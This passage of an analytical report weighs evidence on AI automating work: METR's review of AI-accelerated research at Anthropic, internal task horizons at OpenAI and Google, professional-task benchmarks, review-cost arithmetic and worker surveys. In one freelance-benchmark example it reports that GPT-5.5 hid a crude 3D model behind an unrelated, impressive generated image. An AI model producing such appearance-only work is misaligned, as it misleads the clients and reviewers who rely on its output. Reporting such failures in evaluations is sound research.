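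Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

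Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend, which is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to a nearly threefold one, but they have to trust METR about the evidence that led it to estimate a twofold acceleration. METR has earned some of that trust by disclosing its potential conflicts of interest. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that if it criticised redactions, it could lose access to companies in future.

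Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, according to Brinsa, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR used one of the indicators in that version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast. Both organisations worked from Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be.

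The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains it, the company reaches the threshold when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. One reason for caution is that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case doubling that rate would fall short of twice the fastest sustained rate.

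### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, and stressed how uncertain this was. If the rate of progress had doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest of these.

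Reasoning models are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to these models. Reasoning models can explain why progress across the industry sped up after they appeared in late 2024. They explain less of METR's result, because they were already in use for much of METR's baseline period.

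In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. In a trial it ran in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

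Counting code avoids the problem of self-assessment but has problems of its own. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day to the company's software as in 2024, and called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa modeled what an eightfold increase in code would mean for research. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output is multiplied by M to the power β, where M is the factor by which code increased and β is the share of time the researcher used to spend coding. If researchers spent half their time coding, their output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing else.

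Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how easily code can substitute for other research work. It depends more on whether AI-written code is padded. If that code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a rough figure that Kwa drew from METR's 2025 trial, then eight times as much code is equivalent to only about 4.4 times as much, and the gain in researchers' output falls to about two times. Researchers may also be using AI to write code that adds little and that they wouldn't have written by hand. After weighing these problems, Kwa gave a central estimate of about 2.5 times from coding agents alone.

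*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a randomised pilot that avoids both self-reports and line counts. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight working hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from one model to another, but the participants knew exactly what to improve and could measure it by timing the script, and one would expect AI to help most with that kind of research.

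Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Better methods are only one source of progress, and the other, training compute, is still growing at its old rate. If each used to supply half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If computing power for experiments limits that work as much as labour does, researchers would need to work nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty in the threefold figure, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times, then raises it to about ten because researchers have already found the easiest ideas.

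Kwa gets a lower figure, about 3.5 times, from a formula he credits to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The formula treats labour and computing power as the two inputs to research and leaves out Cotra's first step. Both figures are estimates, not measurements. Cotra notes that ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but a poll in which people voted with emoji can't confirm much. Outside estimates made earlier in the year were far lower. The blog post *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times in spring 2026. By Greenblatt's formula, that would speed up overall progress only about 1.3 times.

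Cotra's larger worry is that the acceleration will compound, which on a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra acknowledges that faster research also uses up ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new pace. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how hard METR looked or what it nearly counted as a bottleneck.

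The five-year forecast could come true even if progress stops accelerating. If progress stays at twice the pace of 2024 and 2025, the 49 months left until January 2031 will bring about eight years of progress at that earlier pace. At 1.3 times that pace they will bring a little over five years, and at three times about twelve. But METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how well it applies to other work.

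### Where AI still falls short as a researcher

METR also tested one of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release. METR's (2026) summary, published on 9 November, called the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, those whose results can be checked quickly and automatically. METR relied mainly on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and on information from Anthropic. It was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI R&D. METR formed this view by 23 September, before it had finished the longer study of the company. Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

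METR's earlier tests suggest why full automation is still out of reach. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, though, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritize. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate a frontier research project lasting several weeks.

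In November, Kinniment and colleagues included two tests of judgement in METR's update, including the one in which METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Press accounts of that test seem to conflict. Newsroom America reports both that verdict and that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar. Newsroom America's two statements can both be true if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful, for example by being competent but adding nothing METR needs. On that reading, AI has improved a good deal at designing evaluations in a year but still hasn't produced one that METR would want to use.

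In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a set of this kind, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, to evaluate Opus 5.5 in September. Judging arguments is relevant to AI research because researchers often have to decide whether an argument for an experiment is good before they have results. Two tests can't establish a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to measure.

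OpenAI describes a similar division of labour within the company. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agent use grew across the phases between January and August, but that high-level planning remained rare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was still alarmed enough by the pace to call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily,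 as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### Task horizons on real work at OpenAI and Google

A second OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, showed how often agents succeed at the research tasks that OpenAI's staff give them. Agents completed 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This is a much weaker result than the one in METR's chart, where the best models succeed about half the time at tasks that take a working week. Google has published comparable data in the model card for Gemini 4, which describes the model's abilities and limits.

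Naam used both sources to argue that METR's chart badly misleads people about AI's abilities. He compared the length of tasks at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time in real work and on benchmarks. He took the real-work figures from the companies' internal data, and estimated the benchmark figures METR's method would give by converting models' ECI scores into time horizons. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizons and 41 times as long as Google's when he matched the models on both sides. The ratios rose to 133 and 177 when he instead used the best model available on 1 September.

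Naam's estimate for that best model is 26.7 hours, so dividing it by his two ratios gives the companies' internal horizons in minutes.

| Measure | Kind of work | Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, November 2026 | Test tasks, mostly in software | 50% | About a working week |
| Naam's estimate, 1 September 2026 | The same kind of test tasks, inferred from ECI scores | 80% | 26.7 hours |
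| OpenAI, internal | Research tasks that staff gave to agents | 80% | About 12 minutes |
| Google, internal | Work inside the company | 80% | About 9 minutes |

The stricter success rate explains only part of the gap between the first row and the last two. If METR's S-shaped curve also describes OpenAI's tasks, a curve through the 12-minute figure and the 46 per cent figure gives a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours, which is still roughly a twentieth of a working week.

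The type of task probably explains much of the rest. METR's test tasks are self-contained, but a researcher at OpenAI may give an agent two vague sentences and expect it to know why last month's experiment failed and which results the team no longer believes. The researcher can also reject work that runs without errors but doesn't answer the question. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original tasks, and Newsroom America reports that people disagree about what the difference means.

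The first of three objections Naam lists to his own argument is that ECI might be the wrong measure to convert from. This somewhat weakens his larger ratios. On the invented curve used earlier, METR's own November figure becomes only about eight hours at 80 per cent, far below Naam's 26.7 hours for September. The ratios of 133 and 177 may therefore reflect his conversion as much as METR's chart. But eight hours is still 40 times as long as 12 minutes, so a gap close to Naam's lower ratios remains without the conversion.

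Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and Naam had little data from inside Anthropic. This could help explain the ratios for the best model on 1 September, if that model was Anthropic's. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, for which he compared like with like.

The strongest reply is that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Staff sometimes ask for things that nobody could do, such as fixing a fault in another team's system. If 15 per cent of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. With the same invented curve, that alone would cut its 80 per cent horizon to a fifth. If more than 20 per cent were impossible, no agent could have an 80 per cent horizon. Impossible tasks matter much less at a 50 per cent success rate. The same 15 per cent would shorten that horizon by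 a factor of only about 1.5, and the gap at 50 per cent is about twentyfold.

METR itself expects horizons to vary widely between kinds of work, so Naam's evidence counts more against people who read the chart as a forecast for whole jobs than against METR's measurements. It also weakens the simplest case for Dalrymple's forecast. AI research is done on a computer by the people who best know how to use AI, yet even there the horizon shrinks from days to hours or minutes on real work. There is little reason to expect a smaller gap in law or management.

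### Whether the late-2026 forecast came true

If Dalrymple meant a single verifiable task that takes an expert a day, at a 50 per cent success rate, his forecast came true months early. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours by early March, and November's results removed the remaining doubt. He deserves only modest credit, because the best model already had a time horizon of more than five hours when he spoke. Even at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached eight hours by the spring. In January 2026, Cotra expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast much too conservative.

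If he meant a day-long task from a researcher's real work, completed successfully four times in five, he was wrong by a wide margin. OpenAI's 12 minutes would have to grow 40-fold to reach eight hours, and Google's nine minutes more than 50-fold. The curve through OpenAI's two figures suggests that its agents now succeed at about a third of real tasks that take a person a day. A 40-fold increase is a little over five doublings, which would take until the middle of 2028 at one doubling every 3.6 months, or until about the end of 2029 at one every seven months. Both dates fall before Dalrymple's five years run out, but Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

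If he meant that AI would replace everything a researcher does in a day, he was wrong again. People at OpenAI still choose the questions and judge the answers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Dalrymple expected AI to speed up its own progress once it could automate a day of research. At Anthropic, the speed-up seems to have started before that, with researchers using AI to write their code and try more ideas. One of them told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement.

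## Trials of AI against professionals on paid work

Several trials have covered a much wider range of jobs than the internal figures from OpenAI and Google, which describe work at those two companies. Researchers give AI models assignments that professionals have done or would normally do, and people judge whether the results are good enough. These trials provide the most direct evidence on whether machines can work at what Dalrymple called "a higher level of quality and lower cost".

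The first two large trials, both from autumn 2025, seemed to contradict each other. In one, the best model equalled or beat experienced professionals in nearly half of the comparisons, while in the other, the best AI agent failed 97.5 per cent of its projects.

### Single tasks from 44 occupations

The more favourable result came from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. From every sector that supplies more than 5 per cent of US GDP, Patwardhan and colleagues picked the occupations with the largest total pay among those in which at least 60 per cent of tasks were digital. People in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. An expert takes seven hours on average to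 complete one.

For 220 of the tasks, OpenAI recruited other experts in the same occupation as graders. Each grader read the request and the files, then ranked two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person and which from a model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

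That score is now more than a year old. The scores of OpenAI's own models had been rising in a roughly straight line, and both companies have since released several better models, so today's best models very probably win or tie more than half the time. But Dalrymple forecast higher quality than humans, so only wins, not ties, should count towards his forecast.

The grading had weaknesses too. Two human experts agreed only 71 per cent of the time, so part of each score reflects taste. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model, because OpenAI's models overused dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself. Some of the models' failures were easy to fix. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and look at its documents as images before submitting them, graders preferred its work five percentage points more often.

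GDPval leaves out physical work and a good deal of office work. It has no tasks that depend on talking to other people, a company's own software, personal data, or unwritten knowledge that employees build up over years. Each request includes all the information the model needs. At work, people often have to work out what the task is, and the models did worse when OpenAI gave them less context.

### Whole freelance projects

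The Remote Labor Index, the source of the 97.5 per cent failure rate, tests whether AI can complete an entire commission. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) recruited 358 freelancers through the job platform Upwork and bought examples of their past work. They added some projects from elsewhere and kept 240 in total, each with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raised the averages to 29 hours and $633.

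One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, plus realistic images of it in two kinds of gold. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover.

Trained evaluators and subject experts compared the AI's version with the professional's, and judged whether the AI's met the brief as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed more than 94 per cent of the time, far more often than GDPval's graders did. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects.

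By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8 per cent, or 38 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Early that month, the newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported 16.1 per cent for the best model.

Some of the increase came from a better setup. The models in the July round had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. This setup can't explain why Fable 5 did almost twice as well as Opus 4.8, which had the same tools. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but its higher price used up much of the extra money.

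A percentage can't keep doubling for long, so it is safer to extrapolate the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The odds rose from 1:39 to about 1:5 in about eight months. If they kept rising at that rate, the best model would succeed on half of the projects in early 2027, or in autumn 2028 at a quarter of that rate. Two measurements taken under different conditions can't establish a trend, but they do show that the launch score was weak evidence about 2031.

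Mazeika and colleagues excluded from the index physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose success takes time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded some software development that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser. Excluding this work probably lowered the scores, since AI is best at software.

### Why the two results were so far apart

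GDPval, according to Mazeika and colleagues, tests tasks that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, while a freelance client buys a complete project. This could greatly affect scores. If a project had five independent parts and a model had an even chance of matching the professional on each, it would match the professional on all five about 3 per cent of the time, close to the index's launch score.

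But this can't be the whole explanation, because longer projects presumably have more parts, and in the July results success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased. The models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing a piece of music, but they finished in minutes coding and digital art that would take a professional hours. The Center for AI Safety concluded that METR's time horizon does not suit this kind of work.

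The type of work seems to matter more than its length. Many of the freelance projects involve architecture, 3D design, animation or audio. They require operating specialist software by eye and noticing when something looks or sounds wrong, which the Center for AI Safety considers the weakest skill of today's agents. That skill is improving, however. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT‑6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took almost twice as long per task.

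GDPval's strength as a test of Dalrymple's forecast is that its occupations account for far more of total wages than freelance animation does. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to showing whether a buyer could hand over a whole project and use the result.

In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the two benchmarks for the research group Epoch AI. They expected higher scores to go with greater usefulness, but thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could do a digital profession from end to end.

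A newer benchmark, AA-Briefcase, sets projects that would take several weeks and deliberately scatters the information the model needs across thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Fable 5 came first but met every criterion on only 3 per cent of tasks, and no model met even half of the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. A competent professional might also sometimes fail to meet every criterion, but strict marking can't explain the results on those 31 tasks.

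### A projection to 2030

In the broadest of these trials, reported in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models on more than 6,000 job tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation involves. They kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that AI could save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time, and turned each into one or two assignments that called for short written answers. People with experience of the work then gave more than 60,000 ratings, based on how a manager would see each answer. On the nine-point scale, a 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits, an 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

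Across all models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 per cent scored at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models produced usable answers about 60 per cent of the time in spring 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. The rates varied surprisingly little between fields, from 50 per cent in legal work to 69 per cent for the written side of installation and repair.

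The title refers to two ways AI might take over work. In a "crashing wave", models go from failing at almost all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at almost all of them within a short time. In a "rising tide", they get gradually better at everything. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide, with the chance of a usable answer only about seven percentage points lower for tasks ten times as long. Measured in log-odds, success declines about four times as steeply with task length in METR's data on software.

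In software, a longer horizon means AI can do work it could not do before. In the broader range of jobs that Mertens and colleagues studied, a task's length is a weak guide to whether AI can do it, so even if METR's trend continued to a horizon of several work-years, AI might still fail at many ten-minute tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the best models in their study could do tasks of at most about five minutes.

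Mertens and colleagues then extended the trend to 2030, almost exactly when Dalrymple's five years end, to project success rates for most tasks of this kind.

| Standard | All models in the study | Best models by 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| Usable without edits | 60% | 88–97% |
| At least as good as an average worker | 50% | 85–96% |
| Better than an average worker | 27% | 78–91% |

Dalrymple said "higher" quality, which corresponds to the last row. If the projection is right, the best models will, by his deadline, beat an average worker at least three-quarters of the time on most written tasks. That is close to what he forecast about quality, at least for written work.

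The projection may be too high. It rests on about five quarters of data, and Mertens and colleagues describe it as an upper bound because computing power and research may not keep growing as they have. The assignments also contained everything the models needed and asked for no more than 700 words, so the models did not have to open files, use software or ask a client questions. The raters had no real worker's answer for comparison, so they judged the models against an imagined average worker, a much lower standard than the professionals in GDPval.

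Written work is also only part of the economy. Jobs that people can do entirely from home account for 46 per cent of US wages. Even if those jobs consisted only of written tasks, machines that took over 78 to 91 per cent of them would be doing work that earns only 36 to 42 per cent of wages. To do most of the work by value, they would also have to take over tasks in other jobs, where much of the work is physical.

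None of these trials tests physical work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that existing robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, which take up 34 per cent of all working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Robots do well at driving and warehouse work and badly at nursing and general repairs. Price is the bigger obstacle, since robots can compete with people on cost for only 0.3 per cent of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

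Unless robot prices fall much faster, the forecast depends on machines taking over most work done on computers, including the parts these trials leave out.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested AI on some of those missing parts, using its own staff's work. Its staff study trends in AI, which involves designing charts, planning experiments and writing up results. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes how one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried in early 2026 to get AI agents to do his job. He picked three tasks that people had done at Epoch. The agents failed all of them, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), but Ho expected this to change before the end of the decade.

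In October, Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch marked the work by the standards it applies to its own staff.

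Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average. This does not mean they were 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

The score can hide mistakes. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. An experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up, but GPT-6 Astra reported the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

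In November, Epoch published results for newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) again found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are nearly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The best result was in data-centre research, where two Claude models matched the standard of a contractor. Many firms buy work at that level, so a machine that can do it competes with people even if it falls short of the standard for permanent staff at Epoch. On research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Hong therefore gives a reason to doubt that a model can fix these problems by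 reviewing its own work.

Eleven tasks at one small organisation can't represent the economy, and AI research is a field in which models' knowledge is unusually strong. The test may also understate progress, because dropping tasks that AI has mastered keeps the score low even as AI takes over more of the job. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

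### When it pays to try AI first

An imperfect model can still save money. Suppose a firm asks AI for a draft, pays an expert to check it, and has a person do the work from scratch if the draft fails. Let a be the cost of the AI, r the cost of the review, h the cost of having a person do the work, and p the share of drafts that pass. The average cost is then:

a + r + (1 − p) × h

Trying AI first is cheaper on average than going straight to a person if p, the share of AI drafts that pass review, is greater than (a + r) / h, where a is the cost of the AI, r the cost of the review and h the cost of a person. If a report costs $5 for the AI, $60 for the review and $300 for a person, the break-even acceptance rate is 65 / 300, or about 22 per cent. If 70 per cent of drafts pass and a person redoes the rest, the average cost falls from $300 to $155.

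A $200 review would raise the break-even rate to 68 per cent, and a review costing $295 or more would prevent AI from saving money even if every draft were perfect. A cheaper model would hardly help, because the model accounts for only $5 of the cost.

GDPval gives a rough idea of what reviews cost. Its graders took a little over an hour to compare pieces of work that took an expert seven hours on average. If the reviewer and the expert earn the same, the review costs about 14 per cent as much as the work, and a buyer using a cheap model would break even if about 15 per cent of its work were accepted. Opus 4.1's score of 47.6 per cent was far above that. Patwardhan and colleagues likewise found that experts could potentially save time and money by trying OpenAI's models first and doing the work themselves if the result was unsatisfactory. But GDPval's graders could compare the AI's work with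 a professional's, which makes faults easier to see, and a real buyer would not have a professional's version.

The economics of the freelance projects are much worse. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it spent the full amount and a review again cost $60, 33 per cent of its projects would have to pass, about twice the actual rate, for it to break even at the average price of $633. On a typical $200 project, the AI and the review would together cost $210, more than the freelancer. Most projects finished before reaching the limit, so the true costs were lower, but even with free reviews Fable 5 would have lost money if it spent more than about $100 per project.

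These calculations assume that the firm tries AI on every project. A firm that could tell in advance which projects suit AI would save money even at a low overall success rate. Mazeika and colleagues measure this saving, which they call "autoflation". Their measure assumes that the buyer gives each project to the AI or the freelancer, whichever can complete it more cheaply, and excludes the cost of the failed attempts needed to find out which projects the AI can complete.

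For very cheap work, even the price of the model can matter. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, written for the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say that many tasks are already not valuable enough to justify paying for Fable 5.2. They criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of GDP, and would rather test models in the fields where AI is most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. That makes sense for tracking the best models, but a test of Dalrymple's forecast has to include cheap tasks too, because the forecast covers most economically valuable tasks. A firm could use a cheaper model for cheap tasks, but a smaller share of the work would be accepted.

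### Errors that the reviewer misses

Missed errors can cancel the saving on the $300 report. Suppose 70 per cent of drafts pass, but 2 per cent of all reports contain a serious error that the reviewer misses and a professional would not have made. AI saves $145 per report, so it stops saving money once such an error costs more than $7,250 (145 / 0.02). An error in a product description will rarely cost that much, but one in a tax return or a structural drawing easily could.

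AI models can make mistakes that are hard to spot. In one of the freelance projects, the client wanted realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make a picture that was not based on it but would have impressed anyone who didn't check the model.

AI reviewers would cut costs sharply, but so far they approve too much work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched people's. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.25 per cent. It also gave Opus 4.8 more than double the human evaluators' score. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm choose between them, but it can't yet be trusted to approve their work.

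### Cheaper work that people still do

A firm can save money with AI long before machines do most of the work. The table uses the earlier example of the $300 report, with a $5 draft and a $60 review, to show how much of the spending still goes to people.

| Drafts that pass | Average cost | Paid to people | Fall in pay for human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | $299 | $294 | 2% |
| 50% | $215 | $210 | 30% |
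| 70% | $155 | $150 | 50% |
| 90% | $95 | $90 | 70% |

When 22 per cent of drafts pass, AI just pays for itself, but people still do almost all the work, because they check every draft and write 78 per cent of the reports from scratch. AI replaces more than half of the paid human work only when more than 70 per cent of drafts pass. The share it replaces is p − r / h, so when reviews cost more, more drafts must pass before AI saves money or replaces a given share of the work. If a review cost $200, AI could replace at most a third of the work, even if every draft passed.

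Reviewing a draft on GDPval costs about 14 per cent as much as doing the task, so AI would replace more than half of the work if more than about 64 per cent of its drafts passed. Counting wins and ties as passes, Opus 4.1 would have replaced about a third of the work in autumn 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had an acceptance rate of 15.8 per cent, so it would replace less than a sixth of the work even if reviewing cost nothing.

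## How much work AI does in the economy so far

Taken literally, Dalrymple's forecast depends on how much work people have handed over to machines as well as on how AI performs in trials. American surveys suggest that by spring 2026 generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, was helping with about 6 per cent of all working hours and saving about 2 per cent of the total. Both shares are rising, but neither would reach half by 2031 if it kept growing at its recent rate.

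### Hours assisted and hours saved

Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 per cent. The figure comes from a quarterly survey of American adults that Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) describe in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, and it is a share of working hours, not of tasks. AI CERTs, a certification company, dates it to August 2025.

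Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used generative AI for work in the past week how many days they used it and for how long on those days, according to the notes to their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*. People give the time as a range, so someone who chose "1 to 4 hours" for every day of a five-day week might have used it for five to 20 hours. The economists report the midpoint of the lowest and highest possible totals. This makes the level imprecise, but the trend is more reliable because the method stays the same.

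The assisted share rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 6.3 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Over about the same period, the share of hours that workers said AI had saved them rose from 1.6 to 2.2 per cent.

Hours saved are a better guide to the forecast than hours assisted by AI. Assisted hours can overstate how much work AI does, because an hour spent drafting a report with a chatbot counts as assisted even though a person works for all of it. With AI agents, assisted hours can understate it. If someone spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works alone all afternoon, only the ten minutes count as assisted, while the afternoon of human work it replaced counts as time saved.

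The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) suggests a similar saving. Of people who had used AI at work in the past week, 25 per cent said it saved them less than an hour, 31 per cent one to two hours, 15 per cent three to four, and 15 per cent more. If that last group saved six hours each, the average is about two hours. About 39 per cent of employed adults use generative AI for work in a given week, so saving two hours each out of a 38-hour week comes to 2 per cent of all working hours.

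Both surveys rely on people's own estimates of time saved, and software developers' estimates were badly wrong in METR's 2025 trial. But surveys of workers leave out work that AI has taken over completely. If a company replaces its translators with a model, no translators are left to report the hours saved. People may also fail to notice AI built into other software.

AI use has spread across many jobs but is rarely universal in any of them. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked nearly 14,000 workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did and which of those AI regularly helped with. In more than 80 per cent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3 per cent of tasks were ones where more than half of workers used it, according to the St. Louis Fed's summary (2026). The highest rate was 61 per cent, for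 reading documents to gather technical information. Nobody reported using AI to drive trucks or collect biological specimens from patients.

### Work that people have handed over entirely

It is harder to find out how much work AI does with no person involved. In a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey, reported by The Spokesman-Review, 2 per cent of workers did all or most of their work using AI, the same share as a year earlier. Even those workers may not have left the work to AI.

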